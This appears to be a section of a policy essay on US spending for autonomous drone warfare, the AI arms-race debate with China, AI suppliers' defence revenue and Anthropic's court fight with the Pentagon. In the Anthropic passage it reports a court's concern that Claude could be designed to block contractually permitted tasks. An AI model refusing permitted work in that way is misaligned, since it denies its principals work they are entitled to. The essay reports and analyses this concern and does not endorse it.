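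The new command needs Congress for its powers and also for its money, since the plan was to pay for its start with reconciliation funds too. A Pentagon memorandum of 30 November set deadlines for going ahead anyway. The team preparing the command would direct the services to create robotics careers by 4 December, consult Congress by the end of the month, and have a nominee for commander ready by 7 January. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the defence secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress did not legislate.

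Once officers have careers in drone warfare and a four-star general to speak for them, they will have a budget interest that did not exist when Replicator began. The idea already had support in Congress, where the Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar command in June, more than three months before Hegseth's speech.

Other organisations were already looking to DAWG for money. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, announced its own autonomous warfare command and said DAWG's resources would help it counter drug traffickers and develop security cooperation in the region. These missions have little to do with Taiwan or Ukraine. They may still be worth doing with drones, but the budget explanation predicts that when a large new fund appears, organisations will cite their existing missions as reasons to draw on it, as Southern Command did.

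The services would gain as well. Hurst said they would carry out many of DAWG's programmes, so much of the $54.6 billion would have ended up with the Army, Navy and Air Force. The November draft went further and spread the drone money across the services so that drones would remain a "Joint Force priority", according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. That suits the services better than a separate command with its own money.

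New suppliers have the most at stake, because they have few other weapons to sell to the Pentagon, and they also have unusual access. Alongside the new command, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare and the technology it will require. Its directors are the politician Newt Gingrich and two executives, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. From Hegseth's description, the study will not award contracts, but a company that helps define what the military will need in twenty years can begin designing it now. With Luckey as a director, the study will probably find substantial use for autonomy. New suppliers have also increased their spending on lobbying.

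By early December, Musk and Luckey's access had not led to a decision, as Congress had approved neither the full request nor the command. Both men received their roles months after the Pentagon made its request, so their appointments cannot explain this budget, though they may affect later ones.

### Resistance to autonomy

Budget interests could also work against autonomous weapons and lead the Pentagon to buy too few cheap drones. The services have spent decades building careers, bases and political support around crewed aircraft and ships. Admirals in the 1950s did not want to pay for missiles out of the Navy's regular budget, and today's services have a similar reason to resist drones if the money for them comes out of the budgets for fighters and destroyers.

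Hegseth invited such a conflict. He named the project to prepare the new command after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbows defeated French knights in armour, and compared the longbow to cheap drones that could defeat expensive older weapons. But while the drone money was in a separate reconciliation request, no service had to choose between drones and older weapons. Senate appropriators faced that choice when they had to fit the most important items under a fixed total.

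The next table compares what the administration wanted to fund through reconciliation with what the Senate draft moved into the regular budget. The figures come from the Senate committee, MeriTalk and a legal briefing, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Programme | Reconciliation request | Moved to regular budget | Share moved |
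|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year munitions contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 93% |
| F-35 fighter | $6.7 billion | $5.7 billion | 85% |
| Golden Dome missile defence | $17.1 billion | $9.4 billion | 55% |
| DAWG | $53.6 billion | $3 billion | 6% |

The established weapons did far better than the drones. The draft also added about $4.1 billion for 25 F-35s, more than it added for DAWG. It added another $1.9 billion for a second destroyer and $1.4 billion for eight C-130J transports for the Air National Guard. The F-35 and the destroyer have large production lines and many workers, and Guard units have political supporters in every state, while most drone makers have nothing comparable.

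The appropriators had other reasons, though. The war with Iran had used up munitions that the country needed to replace regardless of what happened to drones. F-35s are a recurring purchase, so it makes sense to pay for them in the regular budget. DAWG had been managing about $226 million and could hardly have spent $53.6 billion in a year. A careful committee with no stake in fighter jets might have started with a few billion and waited for results. The table is good evidence that drones were easier to postpone, but weaker evidence that anyone was protecting crewed aircraft from them.

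The House bill is clearer on that point. According to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, it would stop the Air Force from retiring more than two of its U-2 spy planes, and let it retire F-15 fighters only if it replaced them in the same units. It would also bar the Pentagon from ending the programs for the Black Hawk helicopter or the E-7, a crewed radar aircraft. The Army had proposed buying fewer Black Hawks and Apaches. Senate appropriators accepted those cuts but added Chinook helicopters.

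In these cases Congress was more attached to crewed aircraft than the services were. That is closer to legislators protecting jobs in their districts than to a service defending its traditions. Restrictions on retiring old weapons can also leave less money for new ones, since the Air Force cannot spend an F-15's upkeep on drones if the law makes it keep the F-15.

The Army, Navy and Air Force may resist the new Autonomous Warfare Command more than they resist the drones, because a command with its own money would take over programmes they now run. The dispute would then resemble the one over who should command the Polaris submarines.

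### The military case

There are military reasons to buy many more drones, apart from anyone's budget interests. Both sides in Ukraine use them in enormous numbers, and Whitney pointed to Ukrainian drones that bring down other drones cheaply. Hegseth concluded more broadly that success came from a system that could adapt quickly, not from any one type of drone. That is a reason to give the Pentagon the flexible funding it wanted, but also a reason not to buy a huge stock at once.

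A second lesson came from the 2026 war with Iran, in which drones costing $100,000 destroyed radars worth millions, according to Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A defender who shoots at such drones with expensive missiles may run out of missiles or money before the attacker runs out of drones. American forces used their own cheap drone, the LUCAS, against Iran. Its makers had copied it from Iran's Shahed.

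Planning for Taiwan is the oldest of the three reasons, since Replicator's drones were mainly for the Pacific. American planners have considered filling the Taiwan Strait with swarms of uncrewed craft if China invades, an idea they call "Hellscape". The swarms would give the United States time to bring in ships and aircraft from much farther away. China's military use of AI is also part of the argument for moving quickly.

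The war in Ukraine and the planning for Taiwan preceded DAWG, and the war with Iran preceded the new command. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the year before Replicator, and Democratic and Republican administrations both wanted more drones. As with the hydrogen bomb after the Soviet atomic test, an outside event preceded the organisation that would benefit from it. The military explanation therefore fits the decision to buy drones in large numbers well.

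Military need explains the amount less well. Verkkouutiset argues that neither the LUCAS drone nor the plans for Taiwan can explain $54.6 billion, and that the Pentagon normally gives such sums to an organisation that commands forces. The sum was close to the request for the whole Marine Corps, which different reports put at $52.8 billion or $57.2 billion. If one drone costs $100,000, even a fifth of the $53.6 billion would buy more than 100,000 of them. The sum is not absurd, because larger drones and boats cost much more and the money also had to cover training and upkeep, but the Pentagon did not show how it had calculated the total.

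The size of the overall request may partly explain DAWG's budget. Linda Bilmes, a budget specialist at Harvard, said of the $1.5 trillion that "the number didn't have any grounding in actual military need". If the administration chose the total first, it then had to find $350 billion of spending for the reconciliation bill, and a fast-changing technology with no fixed list of purchases was a convenient place to put a large amount. That would make DAWG's budget a product of the President's politics more than of pressure from drone makers or officers. However, Bilmes was talking about the whole budget and did not say how officials had chosen DAWG's share.

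### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful document would be a calculation of how many drones each war plan needs. The military explanation would be much stronger if officials worked out how many boats and aircraft it would take to delay a Chinese invasion, added expected losses and training, and reached a figure near $54.6 billion, and much weaker if they started with the sum and assigned weapons to it afterwards. Such a calculation could still overstate the need, as SAC's did, but outsiders could check its assumptions.

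A shortage of money also tests whether Hegseth believes that cheap drones are replacing expensive weapons. If he does, he should be willing to give up some F-35s or a destroyer to save part of the DAWG request. The first evidence counts somewhat against this. In late November the White House sent Congress a list of programmes that needed special treatment in the next stopgap. Press reports of the list mention munitions, Golden Dome, submarines and a new battleship, but not DAWG. The full list may include drones, and a stopgap is poorly suited to funding a large new programme. But an administration that considered drones the most urgent need would have had good reason to put them near the top.

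Field tests will also produce evidence about whether performance or suppliers' influence guides the Pentagon's purchases. Replicator had reliability problems, and Hurst said that DAWG was testing systems with their makers and giving them immediate feedback. If the Pentagon drops drones that fail, including those of well-connected firms, performance is guiding its purchases. Continued orders for weapons that do not work would point to suppliers' influence, especially if units in the field preferred something else. The military explanation also predicts smaller requests if the wars in Ukraine and Iran end and the threat to Taiwan recedes, whereas a four-star command would probably look for new missions.

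It is too early to tell whether a rival will respond to the programme. By December 2026 Congress had not paid for most of these weapons, so China could react only to the announcement. That might be enough to prompt a response, since Soviet leaders ordered a hydrogen bomb less than four weeks after Truman announced the American one. Chinese planners cannot be sure that Congress will refuse the money next year, so they may prepare for the drones the Pentagon has said it wants.

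## AI companies, China and the claim of an AI arms race

Supporters of more American spending on AI often say that the United States is in a race with China. If companies that gain from the spending have exaggerated what China is doing, budget interests may be speeding up military AI through the kind of error that produced the missile gap. But "AI race" has two meanings. One is a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that could do most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people. The other is a competition to equip armed forces with AI and drones. China could be working hard on weapons even if it is ignoring AGI.

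### Belfield's warning

In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, warned AI experts that able and well-meaning people had twice joined races that nobody else was running. Physicists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a serious programme. In the late 1950s RAND's analysts, Ellsberg among them, pressed for missiles because they believed in the missile gap. Belfield worried that AI researchers would make the same mistake about China. If they thought a rival had even a 10 per cent chance of building AGI first, they might support an American sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project. That project took 0.4 per cent of national output in its peak year, which Belfield equated to about $84 billion when he wrote.

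He wanted experts to check that the rival was really racing before they joined in, and to be wary when officials insisted on secrecy. He also reminded them that they could refuse to take part. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to resign, and he kept his reasons to himself under threat of deportation.

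Belfield overstates the importance of the missile gap. He thinks it may have sped up American ICBMs by about five years, but Atlas was already a top priority for the Air Force three years before the Soviet Union tested an ICBM. His other case hardly involves a budget interest, since the physicists feared Hitler and were not protecting anyone's budget, so a country can evidently join an imaginary race out of honest fear. Belfield mentions the arms industry's wish for funding only briefly, in a reply to a reader, as one reason overestimates might be common.

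Readers objected that he was judging with hindsight and had picked cases that suited his argument. He agreed that the early decisions were defensible, given what people knew, and said he meant his account as a cautionary tale, not as proof that most races are mistaken. American officials have also underestimated the Soviet Union, both in predicting when it would have its first atomic bomb and in judging its missile build-up of the 1960s. A shorter version of the argument, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, accepts that some sprints are justified and calls China and Russia real threats.

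Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, has also compared assessments of Chinese AI with the bomber and missile gaps. He has taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese counterparts, which are the subject of a podcast announced in CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026). Shanahan (2023), in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, described himself as the only senior officer to have set up and led two Pentagon organisations for putting AI into use, Project Maven and the Joint AI Center. One would expect a man with that career to stress the Chinese threat, so his comparison carries some weight, but it is an analogy and not evidence about Chinese weapons.

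### Who gains from talk of a race

In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, much the kind of sprint that Belfield had feared. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have also promoted the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The article draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race for global dominance largely a fiction. He says that its stronger forms come almost entirely from the West, that many of its promoters stand to gain, and that the real race to AGI is among American companies.

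AI companies often stand to gain looser regulation or government patronage from the idea of a race with China, rather than defence contracts. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned of Chinese dominance in an essay against AI safety regulation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that OpenAI has cited the race in arguing against rules on copyrighted material, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that politicians of both parties say regulation must not slow the country down. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that the idea of a race brings American AI firms the patronage of their own government and perhaps of others. A company may therefore gain more from the idea of a race than from Pentagon contracts. This broadens the budget explanation but weakens its connection to weapons, because a benefit such as looser copyright rules does not itself lead to more weapons.

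Other companies gain from the opposite policy. Nvidia makes money by selling chips to China, and the US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take this as a sign that the government has not consistently tried to race. An administration controlled by companies that profit from fear of China would probably not allow these sales, unless Nvidia had more influence than those companies.

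Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to build AGI or anything more advanced. They do not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not obviously talk or behave, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to get there first. The qualification matters because, as security specialist Carlos Perez points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, China runs models it has not released, so outsiders cannot judge them. Reuters has also reported that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns, which looks like at least the beginning of secrecy.

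### The case that the competition is real

None of this settles what the Chinese armed forces are doing. Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and documentary film-maker, argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) that the military competition is real and that the United States is badly placed in it. He thinks non-nuclear military power will depend on how many drones a country can make, how good its AI is, how much battlefield data it has for training, and whether it can adopt these technologies despite resistance from entrenched interests. In his view, China dominates drone manufacturing, has AI approaching the American level, and has fewer old weapons and institutions in the way. Its main weakness is data, because it has not fought a war since 1979.

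Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, while the Pentagon's plan was for 300,000 by 2027. The Chinese figure is 27 to 50 times as large, but the Pentagon was counting military drones, whereas Ferguson links his figure to statistics on DJI, a company best known for civilian camera drones. His figure is evidence of what Chinese factories could produce in a war, not of what the army owns. He also cites Chinese displays of more than 30,000 coordinated drones, but flying a planned display is much easier than finding targets while an enemy jams the signals.

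Ferguson discloses that he owns Nvidia and Microsoft shares and is a partner in six AI venture funds, so he could profit from the spending he recommends. But he also argues against Nvidia's interests by blaming American technology companies for undermining export controls on China.

*The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) supports him on manufacturing. It describes China's rapid build-up of conventional and nuclear forces. It says American deterrence is weakening because factories cannot produce and sustain advanced weapons in large numbers, not because American technology has fallen behind, and it recommends investing in munitions, drones and submarines. If this is right, the United States could have the better AI and still lose a war, and spending more on AI models would not fix the problem.

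China does not publish what its armed forces spend on AI, so in 2025 researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, studied nearly 3,000 published notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were private companies and universities, not the big state-owned arms makers. The notices are good evidence that the Chinese military is buying AI widely, but they leave out secret contracts and don't show whether the purchases led to working weapons. In September 2025 the army paraded uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles through Beijing. The hardware therefore exists, but the parade did not show how much of it works without a human operator.

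*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) leaves open whether such programmes amount to an arms race or to ordinary modernisation. A large country replacing old equipment would buy drones after watching the war in Ukraine, whatever the Americans did. The Chinese contracts of 2023 and 2024 came before the Pentagon's request for DAWG, so they cannot have been a response to it, though they could have been a response to earlier American programmes.

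### Competing to adopt AI

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, does not think the United States and China are in an arms race in spending. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI made up only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. He sees an "adoption competition", in which the advantage will go to the armed forces that find the best uses for the technology, even if they did not get it first. Armies similarly had to learn how to use tanks and aircraft.

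Scharre's 1 per cent figure predates the Pentagon's 2026 requests. The Pentagon sought $46 billion for AI infrastructure alone, about 3 per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence total. Scharre's figure would be out of date if Congress approved sums like that, but it had not done so by December.

Scharre works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that treats China as a serious rival. Its *Red Lines* (2026) has a chapter on how China's advanced AI threatens American national security. So one can reject the phrase "arms race" without dismissing the danger.

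Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also worries about adoption. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he says American companies may make the breakthroughs while the government is slow to use them because of its bureaucracy, its budget system and the relationship between the President and Congress. China might get the technology later but adopt it faster. On this view, budget interests such as those behind crewed aircraft are more likely to slow military AI than to speed it up. Ferguson and Scharre disagree about the arms race, but both think adoption is the hard part.

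A competition to adopt AI can be dangerous even if neither side spends much. Scharre fears an arms race in speed, in which each side lets machines make more decisions because the other side's machines decide faster. Such a race would barely show in defence budgets, but a battle could escalate before any commander could stop it, much as automated trading has caused sudden stock market crashes.

Rodriguez also drew an example from him of threat inflation that involved no contractors. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system to predict an American surprise attack, using reports from KGB officers on signs such as stocks of donated blood. The KGB judged its officers by how much information they sent, so the officers sent bogus reports. An AI warning system could go wrong in the same way if the people supplying its data gained from raising the alarm.

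### What the suppliers earn

Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon vary widely in how much they depend on its business. Only governments buy Anduril's autonomous weapons. Palantir, a data-analysis software company, signed an agreement with the US Army in 2025 worth up to $10 billion over ten years. These defence technology firms have much the same interest in a military build-up as aircraft makers had in the 1950s.

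The big cloud companies, which rent out computing power, have much less at stake. In 2022 the Pentagon announced that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle would compete for up to $9 billion of cloud work by 2028. That comes to about $1.6 billion a year among the four, if the Pentagon spends all of it. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count. Investment and revenue are not strictly comparable, but the Pentagon's cloud work is far too small to explain investment on that scale. Even the Pentagon's entire request for DAWG was less than 8 per cent of that planned investment.

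The AI laboratories are in a similar position. In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that the company's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in a single year, it would have made up about 0.3 per cent of that revenue.

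Defence profits therefore cannot explain why these companies develop AI. The companies may still want defence work, for the money or for influence in Washington. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023) and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, despite its slow and complicated contracting.

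Lobbying totals do not show which benefit a company is after. MIT Technology Review found in disclosure forms that OpenAI spent $1.76 million lobbying the federal government in 2024, nearly seven times as much as the year before. But OpenAI was also lobbying about regulation, so much of that money may have had nothing to do with defence.

Former officials give the laboratories better access than sums of that size could buy. Sasha Baker of OpenAI was the Pentagon's acting policy chief under President Biden, and Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council. Both took part in Stanford FSI's discussion *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, which covers supplying the US government and its closest allies. Their interviewer, Colin Kahl, was the Pentagon's policy chief before Baker.

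Executives and officers also meet in research organisations. Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025) wrote *Offset X Evolved*, a paper on military technology strategy, for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which is chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. One author was an Air Force fellow, and the organisation's advisers include Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, and Shanahan. An advisory post does not show that anyone's judgement is corrupt, and Shanahan's comparison with the missile gap does little for an industry that wants alarm. The greater risk is probably that colleagues who know and trust one another will work from the same mistaken estimates, as RAND's analysts did in the 1950s.

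### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether an AI company would give up its own rules to keep defence work. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's court petition, which says the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and that September insisted on having it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the armed forces must make operational decisions but argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon maintained that a private supplier could not dictate how the Pentagon used what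 it had bought.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that the government had historically kept this label for foreign adversaries. The designation required military contractors to cut their commercial ties with the company. Anthropic warned that it could lose billions in business and reputation, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The Pentagon kept using Claude in its bombing campaign against Iran, according to Washington Post reporting cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

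Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, and two courts came to different conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had punished the company for criticising it. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, one of her reasons was that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply its technology, which he would hardly have done if he feared sabotage.

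On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. But the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to block tasks the contract allowed. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November the administration opposed the request, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably grant it.

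Anthropic's refusal counts against the idea that AI companies will do whatever the Pentagon will pay for, especially as the company risked far more than the contract. But a company with so many other customers could afford to lose a defence contract, which Convair could not in 1947. A reputation for caution may also attract customers and staff, and Anthropic was still willing to do most military work. A bigger problem for Ellsberg's account is that he describes suppliers pressing weapons on the state, whereas here the state was pressing a supplier to allow more uses than it wanted to.

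The leading laboratories also called for a slower pace in 2026. According to Ferguson, Anthropic advocated a pause in AI development in June. In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him. Both companies still wanted government work. A company can want slower development of new models and still want more customers for the ones it already has. A slowdown across the whole industry might also protect the leaders from competitors. The calls are therefore weak evidence that the laboratories put safety before profit, but they do not fit the claim that the industry always wants the race to go faster.

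### Where the hydrogen bomb comparison fails

An OpenAI paper on international security suggests that the closest historical parallel to AI may be the early Cold War, when new technologies forced governments to rethink their security. The hydrogen bomb was the most powerful of those technologies, but the decision to build it differed from today's decisions about AI in ways that affect the budget explanation.

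In 1950 the government paid for all work on the hydrogen bomb, so the weapon depended on the President's decision. Companies now pay for most AI development and do it mainly for civilian customers. A president who refused the Pentagon's whole AI budget would not stop most of that development. Pressure on the budget can change how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, but it can do little to change how quickly the technology advances. Competition for civilian customers could give both the United States and China better weapons even if no general or contractor had asked for them.

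AI's civilian uses also give countries more to lose from restraint and make a rival's purpose harder to judge. A country that holds back AI gives up medical, scientific and commercial gains as well as weapons, whereas Truman could have given up the hydrogen bomb without any loss to hospitals or banks. American analysts could have learned a good deal about Soviet intentions from an industrial-scale lithium-6 plant, but a Chinese data centre could be training a shopping assistant or a targeting program.

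A rival's AI is also much harder to measure than its bombs or missiles. Air samples revealed the first Soviet atomic test, and satellite photographs showed that the supposed missile gap did not exist. Scharre points out that countries can compare their tanks and aircraft, but neither side can tell whose drone-swarming software is better without fighting. Rendall and colleagues add that existing tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could both go to war expecting to win. Missy Cummings, an AI expert quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a country can fake progress fairly easily. Its rivals may then spend heavily to match capabilities it does not have.

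Intelligence agencies can still estimate how much a country is putting into AI. Belfield suggests tracking chips, data centres, government spending and researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Agencies can also see drone factories, but none of this shows how well the software would work in battle. Satellites can't photograph Chinese targeting software, so an estimate of it that was too high or too low could last much longer than the belief in a missile gap did.
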